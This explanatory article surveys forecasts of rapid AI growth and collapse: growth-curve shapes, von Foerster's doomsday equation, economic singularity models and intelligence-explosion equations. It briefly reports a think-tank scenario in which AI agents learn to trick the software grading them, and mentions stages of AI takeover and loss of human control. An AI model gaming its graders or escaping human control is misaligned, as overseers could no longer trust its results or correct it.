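# Forecasting Rapid AI Growth and Abrupt Collapse

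## What counts as rapid growth and what counts as collapse

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over much of the research that improves AI, so that progress speeds itself up and world output eventually grows many times faster than it does today. Others expect the AI boom to level off, to crash as earlier investment booms did, or to succeed technically and end in disaster. The two camps are often forecasting different quantities, though they can sound as if they disagree about the same one.

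In November 2026, forecasters of rapid AI growth and forecasters of collapse both found new support. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explained that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had moved its expected date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones) to 2027. Ten days later, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, were 47.5% below their 6 October level (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). The two developments are compatible because the forecast concerns what AI systems will be able to do, while the share price reflects what investors will pay for a claim on one company's profits.

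### Four quantities

AI capability, meaning what a system can do, has no natural unit. Researchers often measure it by time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a system completes at a stated success rate. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, fitted a curve to such data for 2019 to 2025 and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months at an 80% success rate. But these tests favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is messier, and that on OpenAI's own internal tasks the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from the tests predicted. Forecasters therefore need to specify whether "capability" means performance on tests or on ordinary work.

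The pace of AI research is the speed at which capability rises. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about eleven weeks studying internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that METR found benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR credited most of the speed-up to AI. Staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. Those estimates came from informal polls and interviews and may be too high. Even if they are right, they are compatible with the 1.9 figure, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to run.

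The figure of 1.9 also warrants some caution. It describes progress on "well specified tasks", in the words of KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). It also rests on the assumption that a point gained high on the benchmark scale represents as much progress as one lower down. Outsiders cannot check the figure properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

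The world's economic output is measured by real gross world product, the value of everything produced in a year, adjusted for inflation. Its growth has not yet been unusual. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects growth of 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, and 3.4% in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At 3.1% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Forecasts of how AI will affect output differ enormously. O'Neill and colleagues plotted five published scenarios for output per person, ranging from an intelligence explosion (AI speeding up AI progress so that years of advances happen in months or less) to human extinction. They attribute most of the spread to disagreement over artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost any intellectual task a person can. AI researchers expect it, while most economists do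 not, and the low estimates consider only models roughly like today's.

The market value of AI firms is the least direct measure of the technology. A share price reflects the profits investors expect a company to keep, discounted for interest rates and risk. Competition can pass the gains from a better model to customers, and a new law or a rise in borrowing costs can lower the share price even if the model has not changed.

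### The shapes of growth

Any of these quantities can follow one of several curves, whose names people often confuse in ordinary speech. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, and therefore a constant doubling time. It can be slow, as when world output grows at a steady 3% a year. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate itself keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. S-shaped growth starts out like exponential growth, but the percentage rate shrinks as the quantity nears a ceiling, and the curve flattens. In overshoot, the quantity rises past a sustainable ceiling because the correcting signal arrives late, and then it falls.

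A small invented example shows why people looking at the same data can disagree about which curve they are on. Let a quantity start at 1, and let its growth rate over the next period follow one of four rules:

- Exponential: always 100%.
- Super-exponential: 100% plus one percentage point for each unit of present size.
- S-shaped: 100% minus one percentage point for each unit of present size.
- Overshoot: 100% minus one percentage point for each unit of size *one period earlier*.

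So at a size of about 8 the four growth rates are roughly 100%, 108%, 92% and 96%. The sizes come out as follows.

| Period | Exponential | Super-exponential | S-shaped | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 17.3 | 14.9 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 32.0 | 37.5 | 27.5 | 29.7 |
| 7 | 128 | 257 | 72 | 93 |
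| 9 | 512 | 16,213 | 99 | 145 |
| 11 | 2,048 | about 71 billion | 100 | 52 |

Through period 4, every entry is within 8% of plain doubling. With measurements as noisy as those in AI, nobody could tell the curves apart, although the quantity has already grown about sixteenfold. By period 7, the highest entry is more than three times the lowest. The S-shaped and overshoot columns have the same ceiling of 100 and differ only in the one-period delay, yet the S-shaped column settles at the ceiling while the overshoot column climbs to 145 and then loses 64% in two periods. Early data alone will not show which rule is at work, so a forecaster needs some account of what drives the growth, what limits it, and how quickly the limit takes effect.

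METR found that the pace of growth roughly doubled. A single increase like this makes the trend line steeper, but growth is super-exponential only if the pace keeps rising, which needs separate evidence.

### Explosive growth

"Explosive growth" has a narrower meaning, and it refers only to economic output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define it as a year in which real gross world product exceeds 130% of its maximum over all previous years. In symbols, with Y for output in year t:

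Y(t) > 1.3 × max{Y(s) : s < t}

The threshold for rapid growth is 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. At that pace, output would double in a little over two and a half years.

Comparing output with its previous *maximum*, and not just with the previous year, keeps recoveries from counting as rapid growth. Suppose output stands at 100, a war or pandemic cuts it to 60, and a year later rebuilding has brought it back to 84. Output has grown by 40%, well above the threshold rate, but the world is still poorer than it was before the disaster. To count as rapid growth, output would have to pass 130.

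The definition sets a threshold for the growth rate but doesn't specify how that rate changes over time. An economy growing at a steady 35% would qualify, even though its growth would only be exponential. An economy whose growth rate rose from 3.0% to 3.1% to 3.2% would be growing super-exponentially but would be far below the threshold. A brief surge could also qualify. One argument Erdil and Besiroglu examine is that rapid automation might raise output sharply but only temporarily. Someone who accepts their definition can therefore believe in explosive growth without believing that growth will keep accelerating.

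### Four bad endings

People who doubt that the boom will end well have at least four endings in mind, and only three of them involve a collapse, meaning a sudden large fall in something.

A stall is growth that levels off. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from a Brussels think tank, includes one called "Plateau", in which developers run short of high-quality data and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. In one version, a giant training run then brings only modest gains. AI shares plunge and funding dries up, but coding assistants, research tools and digital companions each keep tens of millions of users. The scenario shows how capability can stall and market value can crash while people keep using the technology. Its prediction that progress would flatten by late 2026 has not held up so far, since METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic at that time.

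An investment crash begins when lenders and shareholders pull back. Firms then cancel data centres, and capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) falls. This can happen while the models are still improving, for instance if firms have borrowed against revenue that arrives two years too late. A fall in share prices is a warning of a crash but not a crash itself, because spending on data centres may continue.

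Automation can cause a fall in demand only if AI succeeds. If AI systems replace workers faster than new jobs appear, wages shrink, and households that lived on wages buy less of what the automated firms produce. O'Neill and colleagues argue that if AI brings mass unemployment, governments would need redistribution, such as a wealth tax or a universal basic income, to sustain demand. In this scenario, output is at risk, or at least the part of it that households buy. People who expect this fall in demand and people who expect a stall both call themselves pessimists about the AI economy, but they hold nearly opposite views of the technology.

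The last ending is catastrophe or loss of human control, which also covers several events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi asks of every timeline "Time until what?" He distinguishes between the arrival of a capability, its first impact on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover by AI systems, and the death of everyone. These could be years apart. Output and share prices don't measure who is making the decisions, so humans could also lose control while output is growing and share prices are at a record.

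A market fall such as the one in November 2026 does not refute forecasts of AI capability. Bomey lists its causes as tightening credit, doubts about whether AI spending could last, a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive and votes for moratoriums on data centres. None of these is a finding about what AI systems can do, and Nvidia had just raised its revenue outlook. By 1 December its shares had recovered to about 34% below their record close, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Anyone who treats the fall as a refutation would also have to treat this rebound as partial confirmation, although it came within two weeks and for reasons unrelated to capability.

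Share prices can still affect capability. Frontier research runs on expensive chips, so if a long slump made capital scarce, labs would buy fewer of them and progress would probably slow a year or more later. A forecaster should then revise the predicted date. To show that the forecast was wrong about the technology itself, a critic needs evidence like Naam's about which tasks systems complete and fail.

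### Scenarios, conditional forecasts and probabilities

A scenario is a story about one way things could go, told in enough detail to reason about. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario in this field, as one of many possible futures. A later note explains that 2027 was their most likely single year at the time of publication and that their medians were somewhat later, though many readers took the title for a prediction of the date. The most likely year is easy to confuse with the median, which is the year when the chance that the event has happened reaches one half. If a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 10% to 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years and "never", the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2030.

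Detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely to come true as written. If a scenario has five independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about one in three. It would therefore be unfair to score a scenario as simply true or false, and CFG presents its five scenarios as starting points for testing policies against different futures.

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen *if* something else holds. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Readers who drop the condition get a different and stronger claim. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, so an event that is likely without a slowdown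 is slightly unlikely overall. Zvi puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and presents this as a disagreement with the group, but some of the gap between them could come from the condition. If the AI companies agree to slow down, the group's forecast goes untested, and the lack of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would not count against it. Official forecasts are also conditional. The IMF, for example, assumes that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz resume by March and that the boom in AI demand moderates.

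Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Erdil and Besiroglu call the odds of widespread automation and then explosive growth by the end of this century "about even", and warn against high confidence in that estimate. A single outcome can hardly prove an even-odds forecast wrong, but readers can judge a forecaster's record over many such forecasts by checking whether the events given a 50% chance happened about half the time.

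## Growth equations that reach infinity on a fixed date

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a super-exponential growth equation to two thousand years of world population estimates. The curve rose to infinity late in 2026, and they named the day as Friday 13 November, which has now passed. Such a date is called a finite-time singularity. Since no population can be infinite, the equation must have stopped being valid by then.

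### Von Foerster's equation

Standard models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth, because more animals compete for the same food. Von Foerster and colleagues, who worked at the University of Illinois, thought people might be different. People communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the hazards of nature. If so, the growth rate per person (births minus deaths) should rise with the number of people. The simplest version makes it proportional to population, N. Total growth is the rate per person times the number of people, and is therefore proportional to the square of population:

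dN/dt = N²/C

where C is a constant. Dividing both sides by N² gives an equation for 1/N, the inverse of population:

d(1/N)/dt = −1/C

So 1/N falls along a straight line and must hit zero on some date, T. That means 1/N = (T − t)/C, and turning it over gives a hyperbola:

N = C/(T − t)

Suppose C is 180 billion, with time in years. Population is 1 billion when 180 years remain, 2 billion when 90 remain, 4 billion when 45 remain and 8 billion when 22.5 remain. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 180 years. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it never reaches infinity.

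Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 population estimates, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and let the data choose the constants, including the power to which the time remaining is raised. The best fit was

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.990

with a typical error of about 7%. A power so close to 1 supported the simple square law. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but the stated margin on the date was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day meant nothing. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls it a joke, as 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

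The table compares the equation with actual population counts. The counts up to 1999 come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), and the 2023 count comes from Yakovenko.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | just over 4 | about 12% too low |
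| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 7% too low |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 11% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | under 8.1 | more than 3 times too high |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.06 | nearly 6 times too high |

For about thirty years, the equation's population forecasts were too low. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 *Science* article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) estimates that population fell behind the forecast around 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has it still ahead in 1994.

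The growth rate had started to fall much earlier. Johansen and Sornette put its peak at 2.1% a year, in 1970. Between 1974 and 1987 population grew by about 1.7% a year, when the equation required 2.2%. From 1987 to 1999 it grew by 1.5% a year, when the equation required 3.0%. Because population started out above the curve, the curve took two decades to catch up. Anyone who checked only the population total would have thought the equation still fit long after the process behind it had changed.

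People had fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK. The equation required growth per person to keep rising as the population rose, but growth per person fell after 1970.

In their subtitle, von Foerster and colleagues forecast the singularity only if growth continued on the pattern of the previous two thousand years. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding population steady, and estimated that it would have to roughly halve the birth rate. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population and used the equation to draw attention to the dangers of accelerating growth.

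The paper also expressed "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, and it claimed to date doomsday to within about ten years. It supported this margin by calculating that Charlemagne, using the equation and the population figures available in his day, could have dated the singularity to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The estimates converge on one date, but this shows only that the past trend had been steady. A margin of error calculated from a fitted curve doesn't account for the possibility that the curve will stop applying.

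The equation also fails when extended into the past, where it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Von Foerster and colleagues noted this and explained that the equation describes people who communicate, so it loses its meaning when there are hardly any people.

### The general formula and its weak point

The square law is one case of a more general equation, in which A can stand for population, technology, output or anything else that feeds its own growth:

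dA/dt = kA^p

Here k sets the speed and p is the growth exponent. If p equals 1, growth is exponential. If p is below 1, A keeps growing but its percentage growth rate shrinks. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and A reaches infinity at

T = t₀ + 1/[(p − 1) × k × A₀^(p−1)]

where A₀ is the size at the starting time t₀. The formula is easier to use once one notices that k × A₀^(p−1) is simply the growth rate at the start. The time left is therefore 1 divided by (p − 1) times the current growth rate. Von Foerster's fit corresponds to a p of about 2.01 and a growth rate of 1.48% at the start of 1960, which gives 67 years.

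If something is growing at 3% a year, the singularity is 33 years away when p is 2, 67 years away when p is 1.5, and 333 years away when p is 1.1. When p is exactly 1, it never comes. A small error in p can therefore move the date by centuries, and noisy data seldom settle p to within 0.1. The date and exponent also trade off against each other. *End of the world in 2026?*, for example, gets a reasonable fit to population, including data from after 1960, with a singularity around 2100 and a slightly different exponent.

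Even a precise p is an average over past data, and the formula assumes that p stays constant as A grows without limit. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt this. It derives von Foerster's hyperbola from a more complicated feedback equation by keeping only the first terms. This approximation works while the feedback is weak, but it fails near the singularity, where the feedback is strong, so the derivation doesn't support the part of the curve that reaches infinity.

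### People, ideas and food

Von Foerster's group said little about how a larger population raises its own growth rate. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism, which Johansen and Sornette restate in three steps.

People have ideas, and new ideas build on old ones. Kremer therefore made technology, A, grow at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people, L:

dA/dt = B × L × A

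Output (Y) rises with technology (A) and labour (L), but with diminishing returns, so twice as many people using the same methods produce less than twice as much. Y is proportional to (A × L)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1.

Finally, output per person stays at subsistence level. Whenever better technology produces a surplus, population grows until the surplus is gone.

Diminishing returns and subsistence together fix the number of people that a given technology can support. If α is one third, for instance, technology that is 1% better supports about 2% more people. Population then grows (1 − α)/α times as fast as technology, and technology grows at the rate B × L. Putting these together gives

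dL/dt = [(1 − α)/α] × B × L²

This is von Foerster's square law with an explanation. Kremer tested it on population estimates going back to one million BC and found that the growth rate rose roughly in line with population. The model also implies that technology should have advanced faster in more populous regions while oceans kept them apart. Johansen and Sornette think this fits the differences between Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

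The subsistence step no longer holds. Once families use extra output to live better and have fewer children, ideas still raise output, but the added output doesn't lead to more people, so the feedback loop breaks. Forecasters of rapid AI growth are interested in this old model because output could buy more AI systems that do research, much as food once supported more human researchers.

Later work gives less support to the idea that a single law covers all of history. Yakovenko fitted population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found several regimes. Until about 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, and so slow that population took 2,800 years to grow 2.7-fold. Growth then accelerated gently, on a path that would have reached infinity around the year 3130. Near 1700 the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, and from then until 2000 population followed a hyperbola that reaches infinity in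 2030. Without that change, today's population would be about 0.8 billion.

Yakovenko attributes the jump to fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the air rose linearly with population between 1700 and 2000. The correlation is suggestive, but many other things also grew in those centuries. Whatever caused the jump, it is hard to reconcile with Kremer's model, which holds B constant.

Johansen and Sornette also cite a rival account with no singularity. In it, the economist Robin Hanson describes the history of world output as the sum of three exponentials, one each for hunting, farming and industry. Each grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. A few successive exponentials look much like a hyperbola when data points are few, and the data for distant centuries are sparse and poor. Johansen and Sornette warn that the population statistics for past centuries all come from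 some kind of statistical model, so a curve that fits them well may partly reflect the assumptions used to fill the gaps.

### Singularities in output and share prices

Johansen and Sornette examined whether the economy was also heading for a singularity. They used data on world population and output from year 0 to 1998, the Dow Jones share index extended back to 1790, the S&P index from 1871 and several regional indices from the 1920s. Each had grown faster than exponentially.

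Dating the singularities was harder, because very different dates fitted almost equally well. A simple power law put the population singularity at 2078 and those in the two American share indices at 2067 and 2068. To narrow the range, they added oscillations to the power law that speed up as the date approaches, a pattern Sornette also uses to date stock-market crashes. The best fit for population moved to 2056, and a more elaborate formula gave 2053 for the Dow. Their overall estimate was 2052, plus or minus 10 years.

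They also showed why several quantities might reach infinity on the same date. In their model, technology grows with existing technology and with capital, and the output that technology makes possible adds to capital. Suppose technology's growth is proportional to A^0.7 × K^0.5, where A is technology and K is capital. If capital is fixed, technology's percentage growth rate falls over time because the exponent on A is below 1. If capital grows as well, the two exponents add up to 1.2, which is above 1, and both quantities reach infinity together. So a feedback loop between two quantities can produce a singularity even if neither would reach infinity alone. This result doesn't depend on the date being right, and is probably the most durable part of the paper.

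The evidence for the date itself is weaker. The ten-year margin comes from refitting the population curve to eight versions of the data and excluding the version ending in 1970, which disagreed with the other seven. The oscillating formula also had another solution, at 2079, well outside the margin. For the Dow, Johansen and Sornette discarded most of the fits because some constants fell outside ranges they had based partly on earlier crashes. In the formula they kept, the index rises from around 11,000 in early 2000 to 100,000 in 2026, and they advised readers to be very skeptical of its extrapolation close to the singularity.

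Yakovenko objects that their population fits for assumed dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 have powers of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all close enough to 1 that a plain hyperbola would suffice. Using the data after 2000, he finds that only the 2030 fit can connect to the slowdown, though this depends on his own formula for how growth slows.

A more basic problem is that population data can hardly refute the theory. Population growth had been slowing for thirty years when Johansen and Sornette wrote. They took this as a sign that the transition had begun, since friction and finite size always round off a singularity in nature. For example, a coin spinning down on a table wobbles faster and faster, but air drag and contact with the table stop it before the wobble becomes infinitely fast. The comparison is fair as physics, but on this reading faster growth confirms that a singularity is approaching and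 slower growth confirms that it has arrived.

### Innovation as an escape

In 2007 the physicist Geoffrey West, Luís Bettencourt and other colleagues proposed an equation for the growth of cities. In it, upkeep rises in proportion to population, while the wealth and ideas that support growth rise faster than population. A city below a threshold size shrinks and collapses, while a larger one grows toward a singularity. West later applied the equation to humanity as a whole. He argues that because resources are finite, growth must end in stagnation and collapse unless a major innovation resets the equation and starts a new cycle. Each cycle starts from a larger size and therefore runs out sooner, so innovations must arrive ever faster.

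The date formula shows that the acceleration comes from larger starting sizes. With k unchanged, doubling the starting size halves the time left if p is 2 and cuts it by about 13% if p is 1.2. But the formula also exposes a gap in the argument that innovation delays the singularity, because restarting the equation from the same size with the same constants leaves the date unchanged. To delay it, an innovation has to lower k or p, and nothing in the equation implies that it would. Johansen and Sornette take nearly the opposite view, that innovation drives the acceleration, so another innovation of the familiar sort only pushes growth toward the singularity.

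Yakovenko adds that world population shows no sign of West's threshold, since it grew, though slowly, even when it was tiny. West's account also fits poorly with recent history, because population growth left the path to infinity after 1970 as people had fewer children, without a collapse or a new burst of growth.

### After the singularity

If the equation has been right so far, a singularity shows that something in it must change before that date. On a hyperbola, the time population needs to grow 2.7-fold at its current rate equals the time remaining until the singularity, so it was 300 years when 300 years remained. Yakovenko suggests that this growth time cannot shrink much below a human lifetime, because the process depends on people. If so, population growth had to depart from the hyperbola decades before 2026 or 2030, and it did.

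Two population curves that follow the same hyperbola long before the singularity differ in what they predict after it. The physicist Sergei Kapitza removed the infinity by capping the number of people added each year, which makes population level off at a ceiling. Yakovenko capped population itself, and his curve peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. He rejects Kapitza's version because it implies that the number of people added each year should peak at the singularity, which Yakovenko's own fit puts in 2030, but that number has already peaked and begun to fall. This is a good argument against Kapitza's curve, but it is not evidence for a steep fall. Yakovenko's curve falls steeply because his formula makes the decline mirror the rise.

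Johansen and Sornette left the outcome open, with scenarios that included a severe recession, a gradual shift to an economy in balance with nature, and the settlement of other planets followed by a new round of accelerating growth. The United Nations expects population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to about 10.2 billion by 2100, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026). The UN projection is close to a levelling-off, whereas Yakovenko's curve falls more than a quarter below its peak by 2062. Both are equally compatible with the three centuries of hyperbolic growth before 2000.

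## The feedback loop in AI research and the time each round takes

Kremer's population loop broke once extra output no longer led families to have more children. AI research has a shorter loop. When a company makes its models cheaper to run, it can run more copies almost at once, and those copies can work on the next model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into two steps. First, AI systems get better and faster at AI research, which enlarges the effective research workforce. Then that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The paper, whose co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, concentrates on software because new chips and factories take years.

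Chan and colleagues estimate that AI could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers if systems with expert ability cost no more to run than today's. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models produce). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. The estimate is the first number divided by the second. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, while frontier companies employ thousands. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI already speeds up the company's work but cannot yet design its own successor unaided.

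### AI labour in the idea production function

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates the speed of progress to the number of researchers and to what they already know. The usual version comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ (lambda) measures what extra researchers add. If λ is below 1, doubling the staff less than doubles progress, because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

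growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises. Technology keeps improving, but ever more slowly.

Now let AI systems do all the research, and let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. The amount of AI labour is then computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency, so L = C × A. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives

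growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With computing power held fixed, the outcome depends on which exponent is larger. If λ exceeds β, the growth rate rises with A and progress accelerates. If β is larger, the growth rate falls and progress fades. Chan and colleagues express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

Over the long run, each doubling of the workforce supports r doublings of software efficiency. With full automation, those efficiency gains also double the workforce r times, so progress accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1. If r is 1.4, one doubling leads to 1.4 doublings, then 1.96, then 2.7. If r is 0.7, it leads to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34.

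Ord's paper uses r for the exponent on A in the combined equation, which is the growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β, whereas r here is the ratio λ/β. The two quantities cross 1 together but can otherwise differ. With λ at 1.4 and β at 1, both equal 1.4. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is still 1.4 but p is only 1.2, and by the date formula for dA/dt = kA^p the singularity is then twice as far away. This matters for dating the singularity because we can infer only the ratio λ/β from a period of steady growth, not the two exponents separately.

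The substitution also treats better AI as *more* AI. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because no single AI researcher in the equation becomes cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence. Chan and colleagues consider that case too, and get the same equation by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, an assumption they concede is questionable.

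### How quickly the model speeds up

Chan and colleagues based their timing on estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which uses historical data on three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging the exponents across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39.

Each doubling of A then multiplies research output by 2^1.40 (2.64) and makes the next percentage gain 2^1.01 (2.01) times harder. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress is more than ten times faster than at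 the start.

An exact solution gives the same answer. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate that this equation reaches infinity after T = 19.0 months. (If 4.5 months describes the starting growth rate instead of the actual length of the first doubling, T is 16.65 months.) The pace at time t is

pace = starting pace / (1 − t/T)

so it is twice the starting pace halfway to T and ten times the starting pace at 90% of the way.

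| Pace (start = 1) | Months elapsed | Software efficiency (start = 1) | Time for a year's progress at the starting pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 52 weeks |
| 2 | 9.5 | 6 | 26 weeks |
| 5 | 15.2 | 62 | 10 weeks |
| 10 | 17.1 | about 370 | 5 weeks |
| 100 | 18.8 | about 130,000 | under 4 days |

The timeline starts when AI research is fully automated, which has not happened. Chan and colleagues say the tenfold figure also depends on r staying at its estimated level and on no other bottleneck appearing. They expect r to drop below 1 eventually, as software approaches physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

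The date is also sensitive to r. With β and the first doubling unchanged, the tenfold pace arrives after about 9 months if r is 1.9, after about 31 months if r is 1.2, and never if r is 0.9.

### Improvement comes in rounds

In the bottom row of the table, a year of progress takes less than four days. This is possible because the equation describes improvement as continuous, with every gain feeding back into research immediately. Ord objects that real improvement comes in rounds. One AI system helps build a second, which helps build a third, and each round takes some time, called the generation time.

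He starts by counting rounds instead of months. Each system's ability is the previous system's ability plus a gain that depends on that ability. However steeply the gain rises, ability is finite after any given number of rounds, because it is a finite starting level plus a finite number of finite gains. For example, if each gain is the square of the previous system's ability, a starting ability of 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If each round is a three-month training run, those five rounds take 15 months. The continuous equation with the same rule, dA/dt = A² with time measured in rounds, reaches infinity after one round, or three months.

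A singularity requires infinitely many rounds before some fixed date, which is possible if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes half a year. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

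Shrinking towards zero isn't enough by itself. If the rounds last 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit, and only finitely many rounds fit before any date. If the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, the total is finite. Ord combines the two requirements in what he calls the Singularity Theorem. Ability reaches infinity on a finite date if, and only if,

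- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- ability passes every limit as the rounds go on.

Both conditions are necessary, however far one of them is exceeded. In one of Ord's two extreme examples, the nth round takes 1/n years and each round multiplies ability A by 2^A. Growth is extremely fast, but there is no singularity. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to ability, yet there is a singularity. When progress comes in rounds, a singularity results almost entirely from shortening the rounds, whereas the continuous equation does not separate the effect of shorter rounds from that of larger gains.

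If each round includes a training run of fixed length, Solomonoff's story no longer has a singularity. Suppose the rounds shrink from two years to one year, six months and three months, and then stay at three months. After four years, the AI researchers have completed five doublings, and computers are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. Growth is faster than exponential while the rounds are shrinking. It then becomes exponential, with speed doubling four times a year, a 16-fold annual increase.

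Ord thinks something like this is plausible for AI. Progress would first run at the speed of human research, then accelerate as automation shortened the rounds, then continue along a much steeper exponential, and finally level off as AI approached some ceiling. He considers it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites its own instructions and tools, but those gains probably run out soon unless the underlying model improves too.

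Growth can still be super-exponential when every round takes the same amount of time. In the squaring example, the fifth three-month round contains almost eleven doublings, so the doubling time has fallen to about eight days even though the generation time hasn't changed. Forecasters who track only doubling times could mistakenly conclude that such growth is approaching a singularity. Ord makes the same point about a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Its growth is super-exponential, but if the pattern continued, the measure would still be finite on every date.

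The theorem is less damaging to forecasts of an intelligence explosion than it may sound. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity, and Chan and colleagues say that their equation breaks down near it. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-speed progress into each year. In practice, the equation could stop being a good guide well before T, once rounds can no longer get shorter.

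### Diminishing returns

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow or stop the loop. Only diminishing returns have a numerical estimate, since r measures them directly. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The estimates of r for AI are above 1, which suggests that automated research could more than offset this effect.

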